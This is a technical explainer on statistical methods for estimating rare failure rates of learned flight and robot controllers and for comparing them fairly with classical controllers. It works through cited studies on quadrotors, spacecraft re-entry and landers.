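Subset simulation replaces one very rare event with a series of moderately rare ones. To estimate the probability that a lander touches down too fast, the tester first flies 1,000 random descents and keeps the 100 with the highest touchdown speeds. The lowest of those speeds is the first threshold, which about a tenth of descents exceed.

Each of the 100 descents then seeds a Markov chain, a sequence in which each set of conditions is a small random change to the one before. The tester accepts a change with a probability that depends on how likely the new conditions are in reality, then flies the descent. If the touchdown speed is still above the threshold, the new conditions join the chain. Otherwise, the chain repeats the old ones. The 100 seeds and nine steps from each give 1,000 descents above the first threshold. The fastest 100 of these set the second threshold,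 and the process repeats.

If the sixth threshold is the actual speed limit, the estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million

*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the total number of samples in subset simulation as n + n(1 − p₀)(L − 1), where n is the number of samples per level, p₀ is the share kept as seeds for the next level, and L is the number of levels. With n = 1,000, p₀ = 0.1 and L = 6, the total is 5,500. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) uses the method to estimate the probability that aircraft come too close together. It replaces the seeds with new samples at each level, so six levels would take 6,000 samples.

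If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be

√(6 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)) = 23 percent

The real error is larger because, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes, the Markov chains produce dependent samples, each one a small change to the last. A worked example in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) estimates a probability of 1.27 in 10 billion with ten levels of 3,000 samples. Over 100 repetitions, the relative error was 74 percent, whereas independent samples would have given about 17 percent.

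An error of 74 percent may still be acceptable for such a rare event. The method used about 30,000 samples, while plain sampling would have needed 14 billion for the same precision. But the tester should repeat the whole procedure several times with different random numbers and report the spread, instead of relying on the formula for independent samples.

### Fitting a distribution to the tail

A cheaper option is to extrapolate from runs that the tester already has. The tester chooses a high threshold u and fits a curve to the results above it. The usual choice is the generalized Pareto distribution:

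P(speed > x) = (share of runs above u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical distance above the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail decays. At ξ = 0, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose 500 of 10,000 descents land faster than 1 metre per second, and the fitted scale is 0.1. The estimated chance of exceeding the limit of 2 metres per second depends heavily on the shape:

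| Shape ξ | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 49 in a million |

With 500 results above the threshold, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.045, so the data could barely distinguish these three cases. The fit also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of ordinary hard landings. If a network lands gently almost everywhere but commands full thrust in the wrong direction in one small set of states, the ordinary landings give no information about those crashes. Tail fitting is therefore best for rough estimates slightly beyond the range of the data.

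### Learned agents that rarely failed in random tests

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) showed that random tests of learned controllers can be misleading. The researchers tested policies that kept a simulated humanoid standing and policies that drove a simulated car. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, a tester would have needed to run more episodes than were used in training.

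Uesato and colleagues argued that the cross-entropy method and subset simulation would not work well because the outcomes were only pass or fail. They instead used failures from earlier in training, when the policies were worse. They trained a network on this data to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for failures, they drew many starting conditions, picked the one with the highest predicted risk, and ran the policy from there.

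To estimate the failure rate, they used the same predictions for importance sampling. They accepted each random starting condition with a probability based on the square root of its predicted risk, then weighted the outcomes to correct for the selection. The square root is the best choice when the same starting condition can lead to either success or failure. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three at 95 percent confidence:

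| Task | Find a failure: random | Find a failure: guided | Estimate the rate: random | Estimate the rate: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, guidance reduced the effort needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the effort needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all the conditions that cause failures, while a search can return to the most dangerous condition found so far.

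Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even with a budget of about 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank them. The policy chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that a trained policy fails in much the same conditions as its earlier versions. If it has new weaknesses, the predictor may give them a low risk, and the estimate will probably be too low. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car, which is strong evidence that the assumption held there. For a much more reliable controller, this check would take too many episodes to be practical. Testers could still run it on a weaker version of the controller, which would at least expose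 a method that misses common failures.

### A quadruped that fails about once in 2,800 runs

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of risk prediction for both training and testing. The paper studies a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps. At each step, the simulator chose among 10,000 combinations of bump position, radius and height. The original policy failed in 3.58 of every 10,000 runs, or about once in 2,800. Plain sampling would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

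He and colleagues trained a small network to predict which terrain would cause a failure. They used it to collect more dangerous runs and trained a specialist policy on them. In operation, the network also decides when the specialist takes over from the original policy. After six rounds, the failure rate was 1.47 in 10,000, a reduction of 59 percent. Much of that reduction came from letting the specialist take over sooner; with the threshold used during the six rounds, the rate was 2.43 in 10,000.

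These rates were estimated from about 120,000 importance-sampled runs per policy. In matched runs, the new system succeeded 681 times where the original policy failed, but it failed 335 times where the original succeeded, so a retrained controller needs to be tested again. The original policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 failures expected in the same number of runs without importance sampling.

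The main weakness is that the same network guides the training, the takeover and the test. If it wrongly rates some terrain as safe, the specialist gets little training there, the original policy stays in control, and that terrain is rarely tested. He and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing in a small share of uniformly chosen terrain, so that every terrain can still be selected. A separate check with plain runs would provide more independent evidence.

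The study also shows that a small campaign can provide less information than its number of trials suggests. A physical robot arm made 50 importance-sampled attempts to put a banana on a plate, and its weighted failure rate was 3.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 6.6 percent. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was only 12.4. Any report of an importance-sampled failure rate should include the effective sample size.

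Importance sampling can estimate the probability of much rarer events when the source of randomness is known exactly. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied it to the random outputs of generative models, for events as rare as one in a billion. They changed a model's weights to make the event more common, then corrected the estimate for that change. They did not test vehicle controllers, whose failures also depend on outside conditions.

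### Certifying a set of starting states

An estimate is not yet a guarantee, because a proposal may have missed some failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, provide an upper bound that holds even then. Their aim is to certify a set of starting states from which a controller should succeed. They first learn roughly where the failures are, then draw a share α of the runs from that region and the rest from the ordinary distribution. This is a defensive mixture, and it limits every weight to at most

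1 / (1 − α)

With α at 0.15, no weight can exceed 1.18. In the example with two failure regions, a limit like this would rule out the weight of 6 trillion. Because no unseen failure can have an enormous weight, Dietrich and colleagues can calculate a bound from the number of runs and the spread of the weighted results.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor with a classical controller, which had to stay within a range of heights. The true failure probability was about 1.37 percent. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million risk of error, the method gave an upper bound of 1.38 percent, while the ordinary binomial bound was 1.43 percent. The learned region missed some failures, but the ordinary runs still covered them.

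The guarantee requires more runs for rarer failures. Even if none of a million runs failed, the formula could not give a bound below about 40 in a million at this level of confidence. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about 40 million runs with the formula, or about 14 million runs without a failure with the binomial bound. In the Gaussian example, a few hundred runs are enough for a good estimate only because the tester already knows where the failures are.

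A control variate is another way to use a learned predictor without depending on its coverage. The tester flies random runs from the ordinary distribution and also applies the predictor to a much larger set of conditions, which is cheap because it needs no simulation. The estimate is

average prediction on the large set + average of (outcome − prediction) on the simulated runs

The second term corrects the predictor's mistakes, so the estimate is unbiased for any predictor, as *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* explains. But if the predictor misses a kind of failure that occurs once in a million runs, the tester still needs millions of simulated runs to notice.

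### Small, scattered failure regions

A neural network can give very different commands in two similar states, so its failures may lie in many small pockets instead of one large region. This is a serious objection to guided methods, but they can still work when failures are scattered. Subset simulation's samples can represent the whole set of failures without reaching every pocket, if near misses surround all of them. A mixture proposal can cover several clusters, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest fitting a separate region around each one.

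Abrupt failures are harder to find. If a lander touches down at 40 metres per second inside a pocket of conditions and at 1 metre per second everywhere around it, a search guided by touchdown speed is no better than a random one. A better score can sometimes help. For instance, the lander may have landed gently in the runs around the pocket but used nearly all its available thrust. Measuring the smallest reserve of thrust during the descent would then help guide the search towards the pocket.

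The success of Uesato and colleagues suggests that a learned policy's failures can follow a pattern that another network can learn, even from pass/fail results. But the quadrotor study's learned region missed some failures of a simple classical controller, and the diffusion-guided search failed on requirements with flat scores. None of these results establishes how the failures of a new landing policy will be arranged.

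The safest approach is to combine guided and random runs. Suppose importance sampling gives a failure rate of 2 in a million inside the known failure regions, and the tester flies a million random runs without seeing a failure outside those regions. By the rule of three, failures in undiscovered regions have a probability below about 3 in a million, at 95 percent confidence. The upper limit on the total is then about 5 in a million, plus an allowance for error in the importance-sampling estimate. With only 10,000 random runs, the limit on undiscovered failures would be about 300 in a million, however precise the importance-sampling estimate was.

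### What formal analysis adds

Formal analysis uses the equations of the controller and vehicle to draw conclusions about a whole range of states, including those that no run has sampled. In the best case, it proves that the model has no failures within that range. It can therefore account for small regions of failure that sampling would miss, but the calculations become very demanding for large networks, long flights and complicated simulators.

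In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied small networks, each with about 2,500 adjustable weights, that steer a spacecraft. They approximated the spacecraft's state at a chosen event, such as reaching a height of 1 km above an asteroid, as a polynomial function of its starting state. The polynomial shows how each starting error affects the result, and they can use it to calculate the mean and spread of the outcomes without thousands of simulations.

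In one example, a spacecraft whose starting mass was uncertain by 5 percent either way had to reach that height at no more than 15 metres per second in at least 95 percent of cases. Origer and colleagues found that it met the speed limit in 98 percent. That figure assumes normally distributed velocities, although the mass was uniformly distributed. The assumption was probably cautious here, because the speed would never exceed about 14 metres per second if it changed in proportion to mass.

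The result is not a proof, because the polynomial is reliable only within a limited distance of the planned flight, and Origer and colleagues could only approximate that distance. They also calculated this distance for one starting quantity at a time, so it does not cover errors in several quantities together. They checked the method with Monte Carlo runs, although they doubt such runs alone will be enough to certify neural networks for spacecraft. Even a complete proof, like a simulation, would not cover effects missing from its equations.

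## Comparing learned and classical controllers

After testing a learned controller, engineers usually want to know whether a classical one would have done better. For a fair comparison, they have to run both through the same test campaign and put comparable effort into preparing each one. Otherwise, the result may reflect differences in that effort.

### Three common advantages for the learned controller

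Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined how researchers compare controllers that fly a quadrotor along a moving target path. Their classical example is the geometric controller. It calculates the acceleration needed to correct the position error, then the tilt that would produce this acceleration, then the torques that would produce the tilt. They found three advantages that studies often give only to the learned controller:

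- The objective. Training maximizes the same reward that the test measures, while engineers often tune a classical controller by hand until it flies well enough.
- The tuning data. The policy practises the manoeuvres in the test, while the classical controller keeps gains that someone chose for hovering.
- The coming trajectory. The policy receives the next points on the path, while the classical controller receives only the current one. Its equations have terms for the target's future motion, called feedforward terms, but many studies set them to zero.

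Four of the learning studies in their survey compared a policy with a geometric controller. All four optimized the policy for its objective but did not do the same for the geometric controller.

To correct this, Kunapuli and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight gains, with the same reward and paths used to train the policy. They also gave both controllers the next ten points on the path. The table shows the effect of removing each correction in turn, in a task where the tip of a quadrotor's rigid arm had to follow the path. The highest possible reward is 15.

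| Controller | Average reward | Position error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, all three corrections | 13.79 | 0.136 |
| Geometric, tuned by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 |
| Geometric, tuned for hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 |
| Geometric, no preview of the path | 11.94 | 0.318 |
| Learned, with preview | 13.62 | 0.117 |
| Learned, no preview | 11.56 | 0.406 |

The preview mattered far more than the tuning. A study that gave it only to the policy would have reported a clear advantage for learning, with a reward of 13.62 against 11.94 for the geometric controller. When both have the preview, the geometric controller scores slightly higher. Some studies replace the feedforward terms with an integral term, which corrects persistent errors, but here that lowered the geometric controller's reward further, to 11.52.

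*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses the same search software to tune a model predictive controller (MPC) and two kinds of learned policy. A fair comparison also requires giving both sides the same sensor readings and equally good information about delays and actuators. The morphing-quadrotor comparison did not meet this requirement, because the MPC's model left out a delay that the policy had trained with.

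The choice of test cases can also be unfair. If the tester ran a directed search only against the learned controller, the resulting cases will make it look worse than it is. The comparison should use random draws, or the tester should search equally hard for failures in both controllers.

These rules suit comparisons between control methods. A company deciding whether to replace its current autopilot can reasonably test the new policy against that autopilot as it stands, but it should also include a retuned version, since retuning may be cheaper than replacement.

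### Quadrotors on a level playing field

Kunapuli and colleagues flew each controller 1,000 times per task in simulation. In the main task, the quadrotor started off its path and had to join and follow a Lissajous curve, a smooth looping path made from sine waves. These are the results for the best version of each controller, with standard deviations across flights for the position error:

| Vehicle | Controller | Average reward | Position error (metres) | Heading error (radians) |
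|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor | Learned | 14.20 | 0.119 ± 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Plain quadrotor | Geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 ± 0.20 | 0.48 |
| With rigid arm | Learned | 13.62 | 0.118 ± 0.05 | 0.49 |
| With rigid arm | Geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 ± 0.10 | 0.41 |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller gets a higher reward than the learned one, but this is true only for the quadrotor with the arm, where the difference is 1 percent of the maximum reward. On the plain quadrotor, the learned controller's reward is higher by 5 percent of the maximum.

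The learned policy gets close to the path sooner but then keeps a small constant offset. The geometric controller takes longer to get there, after which its typical error shrinks to zero. Comparing their average error over a flight therefore favours the policy if the flight is short and the geometric controller if it is long.

The standard deviation of the geometric controller's error on the plain quadrotor is larger than the mean. As with the Mars landings, this suggests that a small share of flights had much larger errors. A tester should look at those flights before choosing this controller for its steady tracking.

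The quicker response mattered when the quadrotor with the arm had little time to reach a falling ball. With two seconds, the geometric controller caught 97 percent of the balls and the learned policy caught 99 percent. With 1.1 seconds, they caught 37 and 100 percent, and with 0.8 seconds, 30 and 65 percent. A lander that has to avoid a boulder in its last seconds also has little time to respond, unlike a survey drone that follows a slow path.

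Kunapuli and colleagues also varied the mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 20 percent. The policy's reward fell to 13.35 and the geometric controller's to 12.01. Optimizing each controller on similarly varied vehicles raised the rewards only to 13.56 and 12.16. The geometric controller's eight fixed gains probably cannot compensate much for a wrong model of the vehicle.

The most serious weakness of learned controllers appeared in a test with more realistic motors, which take time to change speed and cannot exceed a maximum. The policy trained without these effects earned a reward of only 2.9, with a position error of 0.86 metres. Kunapuli and colleagues think it had learned to switch its commands between extremes faster than the motors could follow. The geometric controller tuned on the same simple model still earned 12.7. After training with realistic motors, the policy earned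 13.1 and was again slightly ahead.

Retuning the geometric controller with realistic motors reduced its position error from 0.23 to 0.18 metres, but its reward fell from 12.7 to 12.6. A perfect search would not choose gains with a lower expected reward than the old ones. The difference may be chance, or the search may have missed the best gains, in which case even this careful comparison slightly underrates the classical controller. All the tests were in simulation.

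### A spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) compares learned, classical and hybrid controllers on a harder problem. The team is from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Airbus Defence and Space. Their simulated 1,640 kg spacecraft descends from an altitude of 93 km to 10 km, slowing from 7,378 to about 150 metres per second. Two flaps control pitch and roll, and thrusters control yaw.

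The controller has to manage three angles. The angle of attack, between the vehicle's nose and its direction of flight in the vertical plane, matters most because it affects heating, structural loads and braking. The bank angle steers the descent, and the sideslip angle should stay near zero.

The classical baseline is a PID controller with gain scheduling, so its gains change with speed and air pressure. Following Airbus-style practice, the team designed these gains at a series of 21 points along the nominal flight. The learned policy replaces the baseline completely. In one hybrid, a policy adds its commands to the baseline's. In another, the policy multiplies 12 of the baseline's gains by factors between about 0.5 and 2.

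Fabisch and colleagues first trained policies under nominal conditions, varying only the flight path, with ten training seeds per method. The best learning algorithm beat the baseline under those conditions. It made large angle-of-attack errors less often, although the baseline's errors were more often very close to zero.

Fabisch and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. When the starting angles differed from those in training by up to 10 degrees, the learned policies were considerably less stable than the baseline. They also coped less well with changes to the inertia. Slowing the flaps reversed the order. The baseline's performance dropped sharply when the flap bandwidth fell below 14 radians per second, from a nominal 30, while the policies held up better. None of the policies had trained with slow flaps. Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the random actions in training had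 prepared them by accident, and warn that nobody can guarantee the range over which this works.

For the main comparison, they trained new policies with domain randomization. The mass varied by up to 20 percent, the moments of inertia by up to 10 percent and each starting angle by up to 5 degrees. They tested the controllers on the same 100 random sets of conditions, with flap bandwidths from 12 to 30. A flight succeeded if the vehicle followed the whole trajectory without any angle leaving its safe range. The hybrid in the table is the one that adds commands. The intervals are exact binomial ones at 95 percent confidence, and the errors are in degrees:

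| Controller | Successes in 100 | Interval for success rate | Angle of attack: median | 98th percentile | Sideslip: 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79 | 70–87 percent | 0.05 | 2.96 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid, first seed | 93 | 86–97 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Hybrid, second seed | 93 | 86–97 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid, third seed | 94 | 87–98 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Learned, first seed | 100 | 96–100 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 1.87 |
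| Learned, second seed | 99 | 95–100 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 2.03 |
| Learned, third seed | 98 | 93–100 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.76 |

In this test, the learned policies controlled angle of attack more reliably than the baseline. Their typical error was about twice as large, but their 98th-percentile error was less than a third of the baseline's. Fabisch and colleagues wanted above all to avoid large errors in this angle, and by that standard the learned policies did better. The baseline had lower sideslip errors, even at the 98th percentile.

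The better tracking came with larger changes in the control commands. At the 90th percentile, the pitch command to the flaps changed by 0.01 degrees per step under the baseline, 0.10 to 0.26 under the hybrids and 0.39 to 0.48 under the learned policies. This would increase actuator wear on a real vehicle.

Two of the three asymmetries remain in this comparison. The team designed the baseline's gains to match a desired response under nominal conditions only, without optimizing them for the reward, whereas it chose among saved versions of the learned policies by their worst result on 30 varied sets of conditions. The baseline is also unstable below a flap bandwidth of 14, and about 11 percent of values drawn uniformly from 12 to 30 fall below that. Slow flaps alone could therefore explain about half of its 21 failures.

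The result is good evidence that a randomized policy beats a standard nominal design under these dispersions. It is weaker evidence against classical control in general, since an engineer who knew about the slow flaps would have designed the controller to handle them. In the quadrotor study, tuning on varied vehicles helped the geometric controller only slightly, but a scheduled controller with many more gains might benefit more.

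### Low errors from controllers that never finish

Failed flights barely affect the error percentiles in the re-entry study. Fabisch and colleagues also trained three policies with a schedule that favours difficult conditions. None of them completed any of the 100 flights, yet one had a 98th percentile angle-of-attack error of 0.67 degrees, lower than that of any successful learned policy in the table.

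This happens because the simulation stops as soon as an angle leaves its safe range. A complete flight has more than 10,500 control steps. If 21 of 100 flights fail, and each shows large errors for only two seconds, or 28 steps, before it stops, the 79 complete flights contribute about 830,000 errors. The failed flights add only 588 large ones, which is less than 0.1 percent of the total and too few to change the 98th percentile.

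The baseline had the most failures, so early stopping makes its percentiles look better than they should. This makes its poor 98th percentile for angle of attack more convincing and its advantage in sideslip less certain. The remedy is to compare errors only over the conditions in which both controllers completed the flight, and to report the success rates next to them.

Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, tested ten controllers for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, with 30 simulated runs each. One learned policy had the lowest tracking error, 0.055 metres, but a success rate of zero. It followed the first straight section almost perfectly, then stopped at the only corner and stayed there.

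Among the seven controllers that completed all 30 runs, the two learned policies tracked better, with errors of 0.14 to 0.15 metres, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 metres for the five classical controllers. However, 30 successes in 30 runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the test cannot rank the seven by reliability. The test also varied only the rocks and the starting position, not the vehicle.

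The ranking can also depend on whether breaking an operational limit counts as a failure. *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) compared a learned policy with a linear-quadratic regulator, which is the LQG design without its filter. The regulator docked in every attempt and the policy in 78.7 percent. But the regulator broke operational limits, such as the permitted approach speed, on 33.1 percent of steps, and the policy's overall violation rate was a third of the regulator's.

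This regulator could not have optimized the same objective as the policy, because a quadratic objective cannot express such limits. A model predictive controller can include limits directly and would be a fairer comparison.

### Flying both controllers through the same cases

A comparison is more precise if both controllers face the same masses, winds and faults, because neither can then benefit from an easier set of draws. Suppose that a learned and a classical lander controller fly the same 1,000 cases:

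| | Classical lands | Classical fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learned lands | 964 | 12 |
| Learned fails | 4 | 20 |

The 964 cases in which both land and the 20 in which both fail give no information about which is more reliable. Only the other 16 do. If the controllers were equally reliable, each of these 16 cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that the learned controller would fail in four or fewer of them is

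(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2^16 = 3.8 percent

Doubling this, to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction, gives the exact McNemar test's p-value of 0.077. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the tester cannot conclude that the controllers differ, even though the classical one failed three times as often in the 16 cases where only one of them failed. Treating the results as two unrelated campaigns, with 24 and 32 failures, would give a p-value of about 0.28, so running both controllers on the same cases made the test considerably more sensitive.

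Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here, that lowers the p-value to 0.049, just under the threshold, so the tester should choose the version before the campaign. With either version, 16 informative cases are too few for a confident decision. At the same rates, 1,500 cases would give 6 failures against 18 and an exact p-value of 0.023.

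Often a project doesn't need to show that the learned controller is better, only that it isn't much worse. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) sets out a method for this in a study of simulated warehouse robots. The tester fixes the largest acceptable loss in advance, then calculates

lowest plausible difference = lower bound on gains − upper bound on losses

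A gain is a case where only the learned controller succeeds, and a loss is one where only the classical controller does. The lander example had 12 gains and 4 losses in 1,000 cases. The gain rate is therefore at least 0.62 percent and the loss rate at most 1.02 percent, with a 2.5 percent risk of error for each bound. Together, these bounds put the learned controller's success rate at most 0.4 percentage points below the classical controller's, at 95 percent confidence. The learned controller would pass if the project had agreed to accept a drop of 0.5 points.

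The warehouse study set a limit of five percentage points on how far a candidate's success rate could fall below the reference's, and tested its chosen candidates on 3,000 new scenarios. One candidate that had looked adequate in earlier tests succeeded in 94.7 percent of the new scenarios, against 99.1 percent for the reference. The observed loss of 4.4 points was within the limit, but the true loss could be as large as 6.2 points by the study's calculation, so the candidate did not pass.

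The same reasoning applies to the re-entry study, where the baseline failed 21 of the 100 shared flights and the weakest hybrid failed 7. The result of a paired test depends on how many of these failures occurred on the same flights. Even if none did, which is the worst case for the hybrid, the exact p-value would be 0.013, so the hybrid's advantage over the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance in the draws. The evidence of a difference between the hybrid with 6 failures and the learned policy with 2 is much weaker, with a p-value of at least 0.125.

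Giving both controllers the same cases takes some care in the software. If one controller lands earlier or triggers an extra sensor reading, later values from the random number generator can be used for different events in the two runs, and the controllers then face different gusts. The warehouse study avoided this by calculating each random value from the scenario's seed and the details of the event. For a lander, the software can generate the whole wind record and all the faults before the flight starts.

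### Stopping a comparison early

A sequential test lets the tester check results as they come in and stop early, which is useful when every run needs a real robot or aircraft.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a sequential test called N-SCORE. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, and a running total of evidence, X, starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the tester multiplies it:

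new X = X × (1 + ξ × (learned score − classical score))

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one result counts, and the software chooses it using only earlier results. If X reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the learned controller has the higher average score. If the learned controller's true average is no higher, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks.

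With simple pass/fail scores and ξ at 0.5, X grows by half whenever only the learned controller succeeds and halves whenever only the classical one does. Eight wins in a row would take it to 25.6 and end the test. The 12 wins and 4 losses in the lander example give

1.5^12 × 0.5^4 = 8.1

so the test would continue, unless X had already passed 20 on the way. A fixed-size test of the same one-sided question gives a p-value of 0.038, which would be enough. The freedom to stop at any time has this cost.

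Sequential tests detect clear differences quickly. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed comparisons between robot-arm policies that had originally used 2,000 simulated runs and 500 real ones. With pass/fail scores, a specialized sequential test from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) would have needed 1,280 simulated runs and 376 real ones. N-SCORE needed 598 and 286, because it could use partial credit for each completed step of a task.

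Partial credit, however, compares controllers on average progress, and a controller can make more progress on average while failing more often. The underwater policy that stopped at the corner might earn half marks on every run. When each failure destroys a vehicle, the tester should stay with pass/fail scores, even though the test will take longer.

N-SCORE also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, which might not hold if a robot's motors wear out during the test. If the test reaches its maximum number of runs without a decision, the controllers may still differ. In a fast simulator, where another 10,000 runs take almost no time, it is simpler to use a large, fixed number of runs.

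### Evidence beyond simulation

Two controllers with the same simulated success rate may not deserve the same trust, because engineers can learn more about a classical controller from its equations. The simple lander law, with a gain of 2,000, is stable if

0.2 × 2,000 / mass < 2

that is, for any mass above 200 kg, ignoring thrust limits and delays. One line of algebra covers every mass in that range, including those that no run has sampled. For a learned policy, a tester would have to try many masses and hope that nothing unusual happens between them.

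The analysis is only as accurate as the model. But if a classical design has almost no margin, as in Doyle's example, an engineer can find this by calculation before flight. A gain-scheduled controller is harder to analyse than the lander law because the usual margins apply at each design point but do not automatically cover the transitions between them.

The main argument for learned controllers is that they can use effects that a classical design model leaves out, such as motor lag. The quadrotor study supports this only for effects that the training simulator includes. If an effect is left out, the policy may depend on its absence, as the policy whose reward fell to 2.9 apparently did. A policy can sometimes cope with a change that was absent from training, such as the slow flaps, but this should be tested rather than assumed.

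Hybrid controllers, like the one in the powertrain tests, are meant to keep the benefits of both learned and classical control. The protection they offer depends on how much authority the learned part has.

In the re-entry study's additive hybrid, the learned part can move the flaps at their full rate and command the thrusters' full torque, so it could cancel the baseline's commands. The version that adjusts the gains is easier to check. If a policy could at most halve or double the gain in the simple lander law, the gain would stay between 1,000 and 4,000. Each update would multiply a speed disturbance by a factor between 0.6 and 0.9, so the disturbance would die away whatever the policy did. A spacecraft with 12 changing gains needs a harder proof, but limiting the gains makes one possible to attempt.

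Tighter limits also reduce the benefit. When Fabisch and colleagues trained controllers under nominal conditions, the gain-adjusting hybrid learned more consistently and was almost as reliable as the baseline from new starting angles, but it performed worse at its best than the other two learned designs.

Adding a classical controller to a learned one does not by itself prove how the combination will behave. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) tested a hybrid aircraft controller in 1,000 runs with random starting states, and describes this as an empirical check rather than a formal analysis. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile settled on the target, but at each moment that range excludes the 50 highest and 50 lowest results.

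Fabisch and colleagues favour the additive hybrid for flight, even though the purely learned policies succeeded more often. They argue that a monitor could switch off the learned part in unfamiliar conditions, so that the vehicle would do no worse than with the baseline alone. This requires the monitor to act while the baseline can still recover. It also assumes that the baseline is safer in unfamiliar conditions. If the flaps slow to below 14 radians per second, the monitor would leave the vehicle under the baseline alone, which is unstable at that flap speed.

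A safety filter can also limit a policy by overriding only its dangerous commands. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested one on a cart that balances a pole. When the cart had 70 percent of its assumed mass, a classical controller failed, but the filtered policy stayed stable. The filter was active 13.9 percent of the time. Because the policy and filter achieved this result together, a tester should report how often the filter intervened.

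The US Air Force Research Laboratory has flown a learned controller, a neural network that points a satellite in orbit. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the network turned the satellite to its target within one orbit. The laboratory also ran a monitor for unfamiliar situations and a set of safety limits, but only in shadow mode, so the software recorded when it would have taken over but left the network in control. The flight therefore did not test whether a backup could take over in time.

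## Reporting success rates and percentiles

Once both controllers have flown the same campaign, the tester has to report the results so that someone who saw none of the runs can judge them. To judge a success rate of 99 percent, for example, the reader needs to know what counted as a success, which conditions and faults the campaign included, and how many runs there were.

### What to report

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
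|---|---|
| Success criterion, including the treatment of timeouts and reruns | The reader cannot tell what the success rate counts |
| Dispersions, with a source for each range | Ranges that are too narrow can make a poor controller look safe |
| Training ranges | The reader cannot tell whether the test went beyond the conditions in training |
| Faults, with their severity, timing and probability in flight | A failure rate from a campaign full of faults looks like the rate in real flights |
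| Failures and runs for each condition | "99 percent" could mean 99 of 100 or 99,000 of 100,000 |
| Upper bound on each failure rate, with its confidence level | A short campaign with no failures looks like proof of safety |
| Percentiles over all runs, with bounds | Estimates in the tail are too low more often than too high |
| Worst run in each condition | Good percentiles can hide a few extreme crashes |
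| Training seeds, with results for each | One lucky training run looks like a reliable method |
| How the team chose the controller, and on which runs | The best of many controllers looks better than it is |
| Versions of the simulator and controller | Nobody can reproduce a failure |

Published studies often omit the number of trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a success criterion, but no two criteria were the same, and only 70 gave a number of trials. Of the 89 papers with real-robot tests, 19 did not state how many times the robot ran. Among papers that gave the number of trials for each task or condition, the most common number was 10.

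People who watch the same run can disagree about whether it succeeded if the success criterion is vague. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then knock over the cup while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends that one person write the criterion before the test and another score the runs.

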